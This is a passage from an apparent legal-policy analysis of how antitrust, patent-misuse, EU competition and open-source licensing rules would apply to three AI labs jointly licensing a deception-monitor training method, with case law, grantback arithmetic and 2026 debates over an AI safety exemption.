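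The dispute that followed reached all the active judges of the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Princo Corporation v. ITC* (2010). Princo, a disc manufacturer, had taken a licence but soon stopped paying. When Philips tried to block imports of its discs, Princo alleged that Philips and Sony had secretly agreed to withhold Sony's digital method from anyone who might make a competing kind of disc. Princo called this patent misuse, a defence that makes a patent unenforceable while its owner uses it to gain control the patent does not give.

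The court rejected the defence even assuming that the secret agreement existed. Judge William Bryson wrote that a patent owner commits misuse only by exploiting the patent it is suing on, and this agreement would have restricted a different patent, owned by Sony. He noted that field limits in patent licences are generally lawful. The majority also found no proof that the supposed agreement had harmed competition, because Sony's method was prone to error and might never have led to a successful product. Judge Timothy Dyk, joined by one colleague, dissented and considered the suppression of Sony's method part of the same licensing scheme.

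Under *Princo*, if lab B breaches the field limit by training a forbidden assistant, it can't defend itself against the owner of the labs' patent merely by pointing to some other illegal agreement among the labs. But the majority decided a question about misuse, and Bryson acknowledged that an agreement to suppress Sony's technology might be open to challenge under antitrust law. The labs' customers or the government could still bring such a challenge against the labs.

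The case also suggests that if the labs compare two techniques and choose one, they should record why, because the disc engineers' reasons helped Philips. They should leave the lab that invented the rejected technique free to develop and license it. A promise to suppress that technique would be much harder to defend than a limit on the method they developed together.

### What the research venture statute protects

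Congress has made joint research less risky through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, a court must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, considering its effects on competition in research as well as in products. The same protection applies to claims under state antitrust laws.

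The Act can also reduce damages. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally recovers three times its loss. If the labs notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can generally recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs, for conduct that the notification covers. If customers prove that the labs' agreement cost them $200 million, notification reduces the damages from $600 million to $200 million. The notification must disclose the labs' identities and the nature and objectives of the venture, and the government publishes a notice in general terms, so the project could not remain secret.

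The Act's definition of a qualifying venture can include licensing of the patents and trade secrets the venture develops. It generally excludes restrictions on members' outside inventions or other research, unless a restriction is reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or of secrets that members contributed. It also excludes dividing a market with a competitor and most agreements about how members market their own products.

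A clause barring the labs from using *the Method* in an office assistant has a fairly good claim to protection, because it is a licence condition on the venture's own invention. A plaintiff would reply that the clause really restricts the marketing of assistants. The labs' reading seems better as long as the restriction covers only the Method. A clause barring them from using *any honesty training* in an assistant would also cover techniques that lab B invented on its own, and would almost certainly fall outside the Act's protection.

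If an agreement loses the Act's protection, the labs could face treble damages and a plaintiff can argue for the per se rule, but the loss does not itself make the agreement illegal.

### Testing the three-lab agreement

In one arrangement, a separate company owns the patent and licenses the labs to use the method only for training deception monitors, not office assistants.

Using a separate company is unlikely to avoid the problem, even though a company cannot conspire with itself. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the teams of the National Football League licensed their trademarks through a joint company, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence for headwear. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the teams' licensing decisions were concerted action subject to the Sherman Act, because the teams were separate businesses that could otherwise have competed to license their trademarks. A court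 would probably treat a patent company controlled by the three labs the same way. Having independent trustees make later decisions might help, but the labs would still have agreed to the licences they signed.

A customer's lawyer would describe the clause as an agreement not to improve products. Competitors can harm customers by agreeing to sell something worse, even if prices don't rise. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of a similar offence over pollution controls. If a court saw the labs' clause as only a promise not to improve their office assistants, it might apply the per se rule.

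The labs would argue that the clause is ancillary to a real project. A court would look for evidence that the labs shared researchers, data and costs, and that the limit helped persuade them to do so. Their argument would be much stronger if lab A had written in an email during the negotiations, "we can contribute our deception data only if B can't train its assistant on it", and much weaker if someone at the labs had written, "this should stop B from shipping a better assistant this year". The limit would also be hard to defend if the labs added it a year after finishing the research, since they had already done the work without it.

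If the court accepts that the clause is ancillary, it applies the rule of reason. The challenger may then struggle to show harm if the assistants have many competitors or an unrestricted technique works almost as well. Such a technique would also weaken the labs' argument that the limit is useful. The labs have to show a benefit to competition, such as a monitor that none of them would have built alone, but they do not have to prove that the limit works perfectly.

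The challenger can still win by proposing a narrower term. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said that antitrust law does not require companies to use the least restrictive means available, so a small improvement in the drafting would not be enough. Replacing the field limit with a royalty might be. Lab A wants to stop its rivals from profiting from its work without paying, and it could achieve much of that by charging them for commercial use of the method, which would also let customers have the better assistants. The labs would have to keep the royalty modest, because a high charge that each owed the others could raise the price of all three assistants.

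Another possibility is to let B use the method commercially after a delay of 12 months, so that A keeps a short lead in return for its contribution. But neither a royalty nor a delay would satisfy lab C, which does not want the method to speed up commercial AI at all.

| Term | What customers lose | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Labs may use the method in assistants if they pay one another a modest royalty | Possibly a little on price | Rule of reason, and fairly easy to defend |
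| Labs may use the method only in monitors, but may freely develop rival methods | Improvements from this method | Rule of reason if the limit is ancillary to the research |
| No lab may use any honesty training in an assistant | Improvements that each lab could have made alone | Hard to justify, with a serious per se risk |
| Lab A sells monitors to banks, lab B to hospitals and lab C to schools | A choice of supplier | Probably illegal per se |
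| No lab releases a better assistant before July | New products, whether or not they use the method | Very hard to justify, with a serious per se risk |

The terms near the bottom of the table might appeal to people who worry most about AI, because they are easier to monitor than a limit on one method. An outsider can see whether lab B released an assistant in May, but cannot easily tell how B trained it. But these terms also restrict competition the most.

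### Does safety count as a defence?

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would encourage engineers to cut corners on buildings and bridges, with deadly results. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected the defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. He wrote that under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition. An industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its market is itself bad, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

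Safety is still relevant, because buyers care whether a product is safe, and an agreement that produces a safer one can improve competition. The labs could therefore argue that they worked together to build a monitor that catches more deception, and that their customers want it. They would have much more trouble arguing that people are safer because the labs' assistants are improving more slowly. Like the engineers' defence, that argument relies on the benefits of reducing competition.

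Lab A's selfish motive is therefore a better defence than lab C's public-spirited one. A can say that it would not have contributed its data without protection from rivals, which is a conventional reason for an ancillary restraint. C's reason is that competition itself makes AI dangerous. C may well be right, but a court would probably leave that argument to Congress.

Some lower-court decisions are more generous. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the government challenged an agreement among leading universities to set students' financial aid jointly, so that they would not bid against one another for the best applicants. A federal appeals court ordered the trial judge to consider the universities' claim that the agreement helped them to admit more students who could not afford the fees. The labs could cite this as evidence that social benefits sometimes count. But the case is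 weak support for a multibillion-dollar industry, because the court gave weight to the universities' charitable purposes. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court was also unsympathetic to the idea that a worthy social aim earns an industry special treatment.

Judges have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The vote had little to do with the real arguments about whether burning plastic released toxic fumes. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability.

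The case is also a warning about the expert panel that could rule on the labs' doubtful uses. A panel of independent experts with published criteria would look like legitimate standard-setting, but if lab A could choose members it knew would vote against lab B's products, the panel would look more like the steel companies' meeting.

### Guidance the labs could ask for

In April 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which explained how they distinguished legitimate joint projects from disguised cartels. The labs' lawyers can no longer rely on them, because the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies said that the guidelines had fallen behind the case law, risked creating safe harbours that no statute supported,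 and failed to address technologies such as AI. They advised businesses to read the statutes and cases instead.

The withdrawal did not change the law, and it left some related guidance in place. The agencies stood by an earlier statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. That statement is useful to labs that exchange, for example, technical details of attacks on their models, but it gives much less guidance on a promise to keep a training method out of products.

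In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should write replacement guidelines, with comments due by 24 April. They said joint licensing arrangements might benefit from guidance. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the previous administration had withdrawn the old guidelines out of spite and left millions of businesses "in the dark". The law firm Cadwalader found the mention of joint licensing interesting because the 2017 guidelines already cover licensing in part. New guidance could address agreements that are both a licence and a collaboration, as the labs' agreement is.

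The labs can ask the government about their own agreement. The Justice Department sometimes issues a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. The labs would have to describe the project in detail, and the letter would not stop a customer from suing, but they could learn which clause worried the government before sharing any data.

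### The argument over an exemption

An exemption would go further than guidance by protecting certain agreements from antitrust liability. The idea became publicly controversial in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that the government should mediate discussions between the companies, or at least permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

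Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had formed an illegal pact by publicly agreeing with Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claimed that slower progress would reduce the value of paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and sought to represent subscribers nationwide. They did not object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption or for regulation.

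The subscribers have a difficult case to prove. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by companies is not enough. Four executives can favour a slowdown without promising one another anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The subscribers would have to show that such statements were an exchange of commitments.

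Plaintiffs suing labs A, B and C would start from a stronger position because they could produce a signed contract. But that contract would be part of a research project and would limit only one method, whereas the alleged slowdown pact had no joint product to which it could be ancillary, at least as Huamani reports the complaint.

The best argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation. A lab that believes it has a 95% chance of winning may still refuse to sign if losing means paying three times its customers' losses. Guidance from the agencies would not bind those customers. And if the greatest danger comes from competition over who develops AI fastest, *Professional Engineers* makes it hard for the labs to defend an agreement to limit that competition in court, and only Congress can change that.

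*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in the year senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy legislation. Other politicians oppose the idea. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

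Federal officials have also been sceptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and argued for a different structure for safety talks.

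Antitrust specialists seem to object more to a special exemption for cooperation than to cooperation itself. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful, and several suggested business review letters. One wanted guidance because letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition would arguably contradict *Professional Engineers* and would invite every industry to claim its own social benefits. Another warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not say how many people had replied, so they are useful mainly for their arguments.

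The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives Congress an older model that avoids some of these objections. Under the Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and participants have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved agreement. The government used this process in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials supervise the companies' meetings, whereas Amodei suggested that the government would not need to take part in the labs' conversations. Supervision would make it harder for the labs to turn a safety agreement into a cartel, but it would also make the agreement depend on an administration that has been unenthusiastic about AI regulation.

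The case for a new exemption is weak for an ordinary joint project with a narrow field limit. The research venture statute already removes treble damages and the per se rule if the project qualifies, and the labs can ask the Justice Department about the rest. The case is stronger for an agreement to slow AI development generally, which would be hard to defend under existing law. Amodei's waiver might not help with either kind of agreement. If it covered only conversations, the three labs could safely discuss keeping their method out of office assistants, but promising to do so would still carry an antitrust risk.

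## Grantbacks, cross-licences and access to results

A field limit covers the method as it exists when the labs sign, while a grantback covers the improvements they make later. If all three labs promise to share these improvements, they have in effect cross-licensed their future work. Sharing gets safety improvements into more models, but it can also leave each lab with less reason to look for them.

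### What the labs would have to share

Grantbacks differ mainly in how much lab B gives up. Under a non-exclusive licence, A and C may use B's improvement, and B may still use it and license it to others. Under an exclusive licence, B owns the improvement but cannot exploit it. Under an assignment, B transfers ownership and needs permission to keep using the improvement, which the contract may grant.

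The clause also has to define an improvement. A note in the Michigan Law Review, *Patents*, quotes a definition of a grantback that covers "any improvement patented by the licensee". That definition would miss much AI research, because B could keep a better training recipe secret instead of patenting it. A clause that covers know-how should also require B to hand over the code, data and settings, because permission to use the recipe is of little use without them.

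Suppose the labs agree to share only safety improvements, and B finds a change that makes deception monitors cheaper to run. B keeps it, correctly calling it cost-cutting. A replies, also correctly, that the change improves safety because a bank with a cheaper monitor can check more conversations.

B is in a more awkward position if the change also improves office assistants. B must share the change if it calls it a safety improvement, but if it calls it a commercial one, A will ask why B was testing the method outside the permitted field. B can most easily avoid both problems by claiming that the change is a separate invention that doesn't draw on the joint method. The labs would therefore do better to define an improvement as any change that nobody could use without the original method, whatever its purpose. Engineers can usually tell from the code whether a change meets that definition.

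### When sharing removes the reason to invest

Suppose all three labs sell monitors, and B is considering a $20 million project that would make its monitor catch more deception and cost less to run. The improvement would be useful for three years. If only B has it, B earns an extra $12 million a year, or $36 million in total, for a net gain of $16 million.

If A and C receive the improvement at once, customers can get an equally good monitor from any of the three labs, and B's extra earnings fall to $3 million a year. B would spend $20 million to earn $9 million, so it does not start the project.

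A and C would also earn $9 million each from the shared improvement. Together the three labs would earn $27 million from a project that costs $20 million, but the grantback has stopped it. If each lab had one such project and all three went ahead, each would gain $7 million after costs. But a lab that skipped its own project while the other two went ahead would gain $18 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

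A delay can restore the incentive. If B keeps the improvement to itself for t years before sharing it, its earnings in millions of dollars are

12t + 3(3 − t) = 9 + 9t.

B breaks even when t is 11/9, or nearly 15 months. It loses $2 million with a 12-month delay and gains $2.5 million with an 18-month delay.

The labs could instead narrow what B has to share. Suppose $8 million of the $12 million a year comes from lower running costs and $4 million from better detection. If B shares only the detection improvement, its earnings from detection fall to $1 million a year, but it keeps the $8 million from lower costs. Over three years it earns $27 million, so the project is worth doing.

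| Term | B's earnings | B's share of the cost | B's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grantback | $36 million | $20 million | +$16 million |
| Share everything at once | $9 million | $20 million | −$11 million |
| Share everything after 12 months | $18 million | $20 million | −$2 million |
| Share everything after 18 months | $22.5 million | $20 million | +$2.5 million |
| Share only better detection, at once | $27 million | $20 million | +$7 million |
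| Share everything at once and split the cost | $9 million | $6.7 million | +$2.3 million |

The narrower clause works only if B can predict how the labs' expert panel will apply it. If the panel later decides that cheaper monitoring is also a safety improvement, B loses $11 million instead of gaining $7 million. The project is worth the risk only if B is at least 61% confident that the panel would rule in its favour.

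A safety-only grantback can also steer research away from the safety improvements it is meant to spread. Suppose B can do the two halves separately, spending $12 million on lower costs and $8 million on better detection. The cost-cutting half earns B $24 million. The detection half would earn $12 million if B kept it to itself, but only $3 million if B had to share it, so B does the cost-cutting and drops the detection. The labs could avoid this by paying for detection research together. Each would contribute about $2.7 million and earn $3 million, making a small profit.

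A grantback does not always do this much damage. B would still go ahead with a project costing $5 million if it had to share the results immediately, provided the earnings were the same. If A and C would have independently discovered the improvement costing $20 million within six months, B would have earned only $13.5 million without a grantback, so it would not have invested anyway. Such independent discovery may be fairly common in AI, where labs often reach similar ideas at about the same time.

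### US law on grantbacks

The leading American case is about a machine that made transparent packages, filled them with goods such as candy, and sealed them. In 1937 the Transparent-Wrap company sold its business in the United States, Canada and Mexico to Stokes & Smith and granted it an exclusive licence to make and sell the machine there. In return, Stokes & Smith promised to hand over the rights to patent its improvements. The promise covered improvements in making and closing the package, but not in filling it, so the parties limited their grantback by function, as the labs might.

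Some years later, Transparent-Wrap learned that Stokes & Smith had patented improvements. It demanded the patents and threatened to end the licence. Stokes & Smith sued, and an appeals court held the clause unenforceable because Transparent-Wrap was using one patent to force a licensee to give up others. The court also noted that the improvement patents would expire later than the original ones, so Stokes & Smith would have to keep renewing the licence or lose the use of its own inventions.

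The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Transparent-Wrap Machine Corp. v. Stokes & Smith Co.* (1947). Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that Congress lets patent owners sell their patents, and that it makes no difference whether the buyer pays in cash or with a licence to another patent. The Court held only that such a clause is not illegal per se. Douglas warned that a company could use grantbacks to collect the inventions of an entire industry and keep control after its basic patent expired. He cited *Hartford-Empire*, the glass industry case, and left the antitrust questions open for the lower court.

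Douglas also considered the argument that a licensee will invent less if it has to give its inventions away, but it did not persuade him on these facts, because Stokes & Smith could use each improvement immediately and paid no extra royalty for it. But Stokes & Smith had the exclusive right to sell the machine in North America, so no rival there would receive its improvements. Its position was closer to lab B's with no grantback than to lab B's if it had to share everything at once. The decision helps the labs to show that their clause is not automatically unlawful, but Douglas's answer about incentives does not apply to three competitors.

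Federal antitrust agencies pay more attention to incentives. Under section 5.6 of the 2017 licensing guidelines, they assess grantbacks by the rule of reason and consider non-exclusive ones less likely to harm competition. An important factor is whether the licensor has market power in the technology or in research. If a grantback would significantly reduce licensees' incentive to improve the technology, the agencies consider whether other benefits make up for it, such as wider use of the improvements or a greater willingness to license the original invention. The Justice Department said the 2017 update was not meant to change its approach to enforcement, and the grantback section had been much the same since 1995.

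### The car makers' smog agreement

In 1955 the main American car makers agreed to license one another, without royalties, their patents on devices that reduced vehicle pollution. Los Angeles had severe smog, and the agreement seemed to serve the public because each company could use the others' inventions in its cars.

The Justice Department took a different view in January 1969, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The suit alleged a sixteen-year conspiracy to prevent and delay pollution controls, according to Pop History Dig, a popular history site. According to the court's opinion, reproduced by vLex, the government accused the companies of eliminating competition in research, development, manufacture and installation, and in buying patents from others.

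The cross-licence was part of the alleged scheme. The government said the companies had also agreed to install devices on the same date and had repeatedly tried to postpone it. It also said they had agreed to jointly appraise any patent an outsider offered to one of them, and that any company that bought the patent would seek the same price for the others. Time reported the accusation that this held down what outside inventors could earn, and the government's claim that the companies introduced one set of controls only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

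A car maker in this arrangement had the same problem as lab B, because rivals would receive its invention free. It also had little to gain from inventing a device, since a driver who pays for a cleaner exhaust gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. California law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices, so a company that proved the technology worked would help impose its cost on itself and everyone else. It is therefore hard to say how much of any delay came from the cross-licence and how much from the companies' shared interest in avoiding regulation.

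No court settled the question. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. After eight months of negotiation, the parties agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and the judge approved it in October 1969. Private plaintiffs later challenged the 1955 agreement in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, but the court noted they had conceded that their suit did not involve proof of any specific delay. The case is therefore better evidence of the government's concerns than of how a royalty-free cross-licence affects research.

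The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). It also ended the 1955 agreement and required the companies to license their existing pollution-control patents, without royalties, to anyone who applied. The government had earlier objected to royalty-free licensing, which can discourage research when companies promise to share inventions they have not yet made. The decree's requirement covered inventions the companies had already made, so it could not remove the reason to make them.

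The labs' agreement would look much less like the car makers' if each lab stayed free to release improvements whenever it wanted, deal with outside inventors on its own, and tell regulators what it thought was possible. The last freedom matters because regulators can require better monitoring only if somebody tells them it exists.

### The Alliance for Open Media

A grantback can also bind parties that did not help write it. The Alliance for Open Media, a group of technology companies including Google, Amazon, Netflix and Microsoft, developed a video format called AV1. Its members license the patents needed for AV1 without royalties. In return, a company that makes AV1 products must license its own patents on the same terms if they are needed for AV1.

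In 2022 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, began a preliminary inquiry because it was concerned that the Alliance might be imposing royalty-free cross-licences on inventors who had not been members when the group created AV1. The Commission wanted to know whether the terms made it harder for these inventors to compete and reduced their incentive to innovate. The best argument for the terms is that without them, a company could use everyone else's patents for free while charging for its own.

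The Commission closed the inquiry in May 2023, citing its priorities, and said the closure was not a finding on whether the terms complied with the law, so the labs could not cite it as approval. They would face a similar complaint if they offered their method free to company D on condition that D gave them every improvement, especially if D's only product was a better monitor.

### Access to results under European law

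The labs sell in Europe, so they would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A challenger must first prove that an agreement restricts competition. The companies can then defend it by proving that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

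The American argument about ancillary restraints is harder to win in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026), a restriction counts as ancillary only if the companies could not cooperate without it. Showing that the project would be more difficult or less profitable is not enough. Lab A would therefore need evidence that the project would not have happened without a field limit. An email saying that it would prefer not to share its data without one would be of little use.

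Companies can avoid this individual assessment if their agreement qualifies for a block exemption, a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts joint research and development agreements only if all the parties have full access to the final results, both for further research and for exploitation, which includes applying the technology, selling products made with it and licensing it. A safety-only limit seems to conflict with that condition.

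The labs can reasonably defend their limits on exploitation, because the Regulation lets parties limit access when they "specialise in the context of exploitation", and its definition of specialisation includes restricting one another to certain fields of use. The labs would say that this describes their promise to use the method for monitors and not for office assistants. A challenger could reply that specialisation means dividing up the work, as when one company manufactures for all the parties, whereas the labs have agreed that nobody will do the excluded work. The wording of the definition seems to favour the labs.

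The Regulation has no matching exception that lets commercial developers limit access for further research, and it defines research broadly enough to include experiments and technical testing. If the labs barred B from experimenting with the method on a coding model, they would probably lose the exemption, even if B never released that model.

The labs could solve this by allowing any research and limiting only what they deploy or sell. Lab A might accept that, but lab C would object because B could prepare a better coding assistant for when the limit expired. The Regulation also lets the parties charge one another for access, as long as the price is not so high that it impedes access, so a modest royalty would fit the European rules more easily than a ban.

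The three labs would probably be too large for the exemption anyway. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign, and the hypothetical labs have 70% of the sales of office assistants. Those sales would probably count even though the agreement concerns monitors. Under the Regulation, companies are competitors if they supply products that the new technology could improve, and a dual-use method could improve office assistants whatever the labs promise about using it there. The agreement could still be legal, but the labs would have to defend it under Article 101 itself.

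### The 2026 licensing rules

A separate block exemption covers technology licences. The Commission replaced the 2014 version in April 2026 (European Commission, *Technology licensing agreements*, 2026). The new rules took effect on 1 May 2026 and run until the end of April 2038 (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877*, 2026). They apply only to licences between two companies and exclude patent pools and licences that fall under the research regulation. They would not exempt the three-lab agreement, though they might exempt a later licence from one lab to company D. The accompanying guidelines are still useful to the labs as evidence of how the Commission regards particular terms.

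The guidelines are fairly favourable to field limits. The exemption covers a field limit between competitors if their combined share of any relevant market is no more than 20%. Above that level, the European Commission is most concerned about cross-licences that give each competitor a different field, because each may then stop competing in the other's. It considers a cross-licence unlikely to restrict competition if both companies may use each other's technology in the same fields. The labs' limit gives all three the same field, since each may train monitors but not office assistants.

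As in the United States, the limit should not extend to techniques that B already owns, because the Commission would regard that as market sharing. The Commission is also less worried when the parties define the field by "identified and meaningful technical characteristics" of the product. "Models that read another system's output and flag signs of deception" might meet that description, but "safety purposes" would not.

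Under the 2026 rules, a grantback clause loses the exemption if it requires the licensee to assign its improvements to the licensor or license them to it exclusively, although the rest of the licence can remain exempt. The clause in the packaging-machine case would have lost the exemption. The exemption covers a non-exclusive grantback, even if only the licensee has to share and the licensor may pass the improvement on to its other licensees. The Commission thinks such terms can spread new technology, particularly when every licensee knows it will receive the same improvements as the others.

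That reassurance is weaker for large competitors. The Commission warns that rivals who must share all their improvements may be unable to gain a lead over one another, which is what happened to lab B in the numerical example. It also says, in its guidance on settling patent disputes, that companies that only want to stop blocking each other's existing technology do not need to promise to share future inventions. The labs have a better reason to share, because a monitor that catches more deception protects more people if all three sell it. But they would have to show that a delayed or paid-for grantback would not work as well.

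For patent pools, the Commission recommends non-exclusive grantbacks that cover only developments "essential or important to the use of the pooled technology". A clause limited to changes that nobody could use without the original method would probably meet that standard. It would give A and C the improved version of the joint method and let B keep any technique that works without that method.

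## Royalty-free and open licences

A contract binds only the three labs, but many other companies train models, and a method that reduces deception does more good if they use it too. The labs could license it to everyone free of charge. People tend to call any such offer "open", which conflates three choices: whether users pay, who can get a licence, and what licensees may do with the method. If a free licence open to anyone covers only safety uses, Company D could hold one and still infringe the patent by using the method to train an office assistant.

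### A free licence with a field limit

The W3C, which publishes technical standards for the web, allows royalty-free patent licences that are limited to particular uses. In its decision to adopt a royalty-free patent policy, reproduced in Cover Pages (2003), the W3C noted that many early contributors to the web could have sought patents or charged fees for their work. Under the current policy, a company that joins a working group agrees to license, without royalties, every patent needed to implement the group's standard. The company can exclude particular patents, but it has to name them, normally within 150 days of the first public draft. The licence must be available to everyone and last as long as the patents do, but the company may limit it to products that implement the standard and to what the standard requires.

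Suppose a company has patented a way of compressing images, and the standard for a web image format uses it. Anyone may build the compression into a browser that follows the standard. A manufacturer that uses the compression in a hospital scanner with its own image format needs separate permission, which the patent owner may charge for.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may freely change and share, objected to this limit in *FSF's Position on W3 Consortium “Royalty-Free” Patent Policy* (2003). It pointed out that a programmer whose changes made a program depart even slightly from the standard would lose the patent licence's protection. In 2012 the foundation learned that the W3C does not let patent owners restrict a licence to one kind of software or platform, but it kept its objection to the remaining limit. The foundation is right that the limit restricts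 users' freedom to modify a program. The best defence of the limit is that companies give up patents to get a common standard, and fewer would join if they also lost the right to charge for every other use.

The labs could copy this arrangement for deception monitors by writing a technical specification and letting anyone use the method, free of charge, to build a monitor that meets it. This would give outsiders a clearer boundary than "safety purposes", but a monitor maker who found a better design outside the specification would need new permission. That is a drawback when the models being monitored keep changing. The labs could not add a safety-only clause under the W3C's own rules, which forbid other restrictions on a licensee's behaviour.

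### Why a safety-only licence cannot be open source

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that an open source licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour. It gives business and genetic research as examples, and explains that the rule is meant to encourage commercial users to join the community. A safety-only licence is therefore not open source under this definition. Neither is a licence that bans only weapons uses, because the rule makes no exception for good causes.

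The definition would also make a use limit harder to enforce. The rights must pass automatically to everyone who receives the program, so the labs could not require each new user to sign a promise. A licence also may not depend on the user clicking to accept it, although courts enforce clicked terms more readily than terms on an obscure web page.

The labs can still publish their code under a safety-only licence if they don't call it open source. Combining it with code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) would be harder. The GPL is a copyleft licence, meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must give recipients the same freedoms. Version 2 forbids distributors from adding their own restrictions, so if the labs built their training code on somebody else's GPL program, they could not distribute the result under a safety-only licence.

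The rule is weaker against the original author. *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Kühn, 2026) describes companies that released their own programs under version 2 "except" for commercial use, which left users with a self-contradictory licence. Version 3 lets users delete the added restriction. *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions* (Siewicz, 2023) explains that the author gives this permission by choosing the licence. If the labs released their code "under GPLv3, for safety uses only", company D could delete the restriction and use the code for anything.

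D would be taking some legal risk. In a dispute over Neo4j's database software, a federal trial court sided with the company that had added the restriction. Kühn, an expert witness for the other side, calls that decision highly problematic and notes that the case ended by voluntary dismissal before an appeals court could rule.

If the labs released the code under GPLv3, they also could not use their patent to enforce the field limit. According to the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*, anyone who writes or modifies a program and distributes it under GPLv3 must give recipients any patent permission they need to exercise the rights the licence grants.

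### What a lab gives up under Apache 2.0

AI developers more often choose a permissive licence, which lets people put the code into closed products. One popular example, the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), explicitly addresses patents.

If lab A owns the patent and releases its training code under Apache 2.0, everyone gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use and sell that code. The licence covers every claim in A's patents that the code necessarily infringes. A cannot withdraw it if D trains an office assistant, or if an expert panel later decides the method has become too commercial.

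D loses the patent licence only if it files a patent suit alleging that the code infringes. The licence ends on the day D files, whether D is suing A or another user. D keeps its copyright licence, and it can sue A over an unrelated product without losing either licence. The clause discourages patent suits over the code but does not restrict how people use the code.

Lab A keeps its trademarks, its patents on techniques that the code does not use, and any later improvement it chooses not to contribute. It may also keep some rights against a rival that writes its own version from the published paper, since the patent licence is tied to the released code. Those rights are worth very little in practice, because the rival can use A's code instead.

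An Apache 2.0 release may not protect users if a separate company owns the patent, because the licence covers only patent claims that a contributor has the power to license. If the owner has licensed A only to train monitors, A cannot give D permission to train assistants. D might see a familiar open-source licence, use the code to train an assistant, and infringe the owner's patent. A court might refuse to let the owner sue if the owner had knowingly let A mislead people, but D shouldn't have to rely on that. The owner should release the code itself or say in writing which patents the release covers.

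### Licences that forbid listed harms

Researchers first proposed AI licences with behavioural-use clauses in 2018, calling them Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Contractor and colleagues argued for them in detail in 2022. Similar neural networks can find cancer in a mammogram or recognise faces, so a developer who publishes one has little control over how others use it. The developer could withhold the model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2, or release it without restrictions. A licence that allowed most uses and banned a few seemed a reasonable compromise. Developers could also enforce it, unlike the ethical guidelines that companies were publishing at the time.

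Their argument is strongest for things that are expensive to recreate. They noted that GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train, so someone who disliked its licence could not easily build a substitute. But D can write its own code for a training method from a published paper, unless a patent prevents it.

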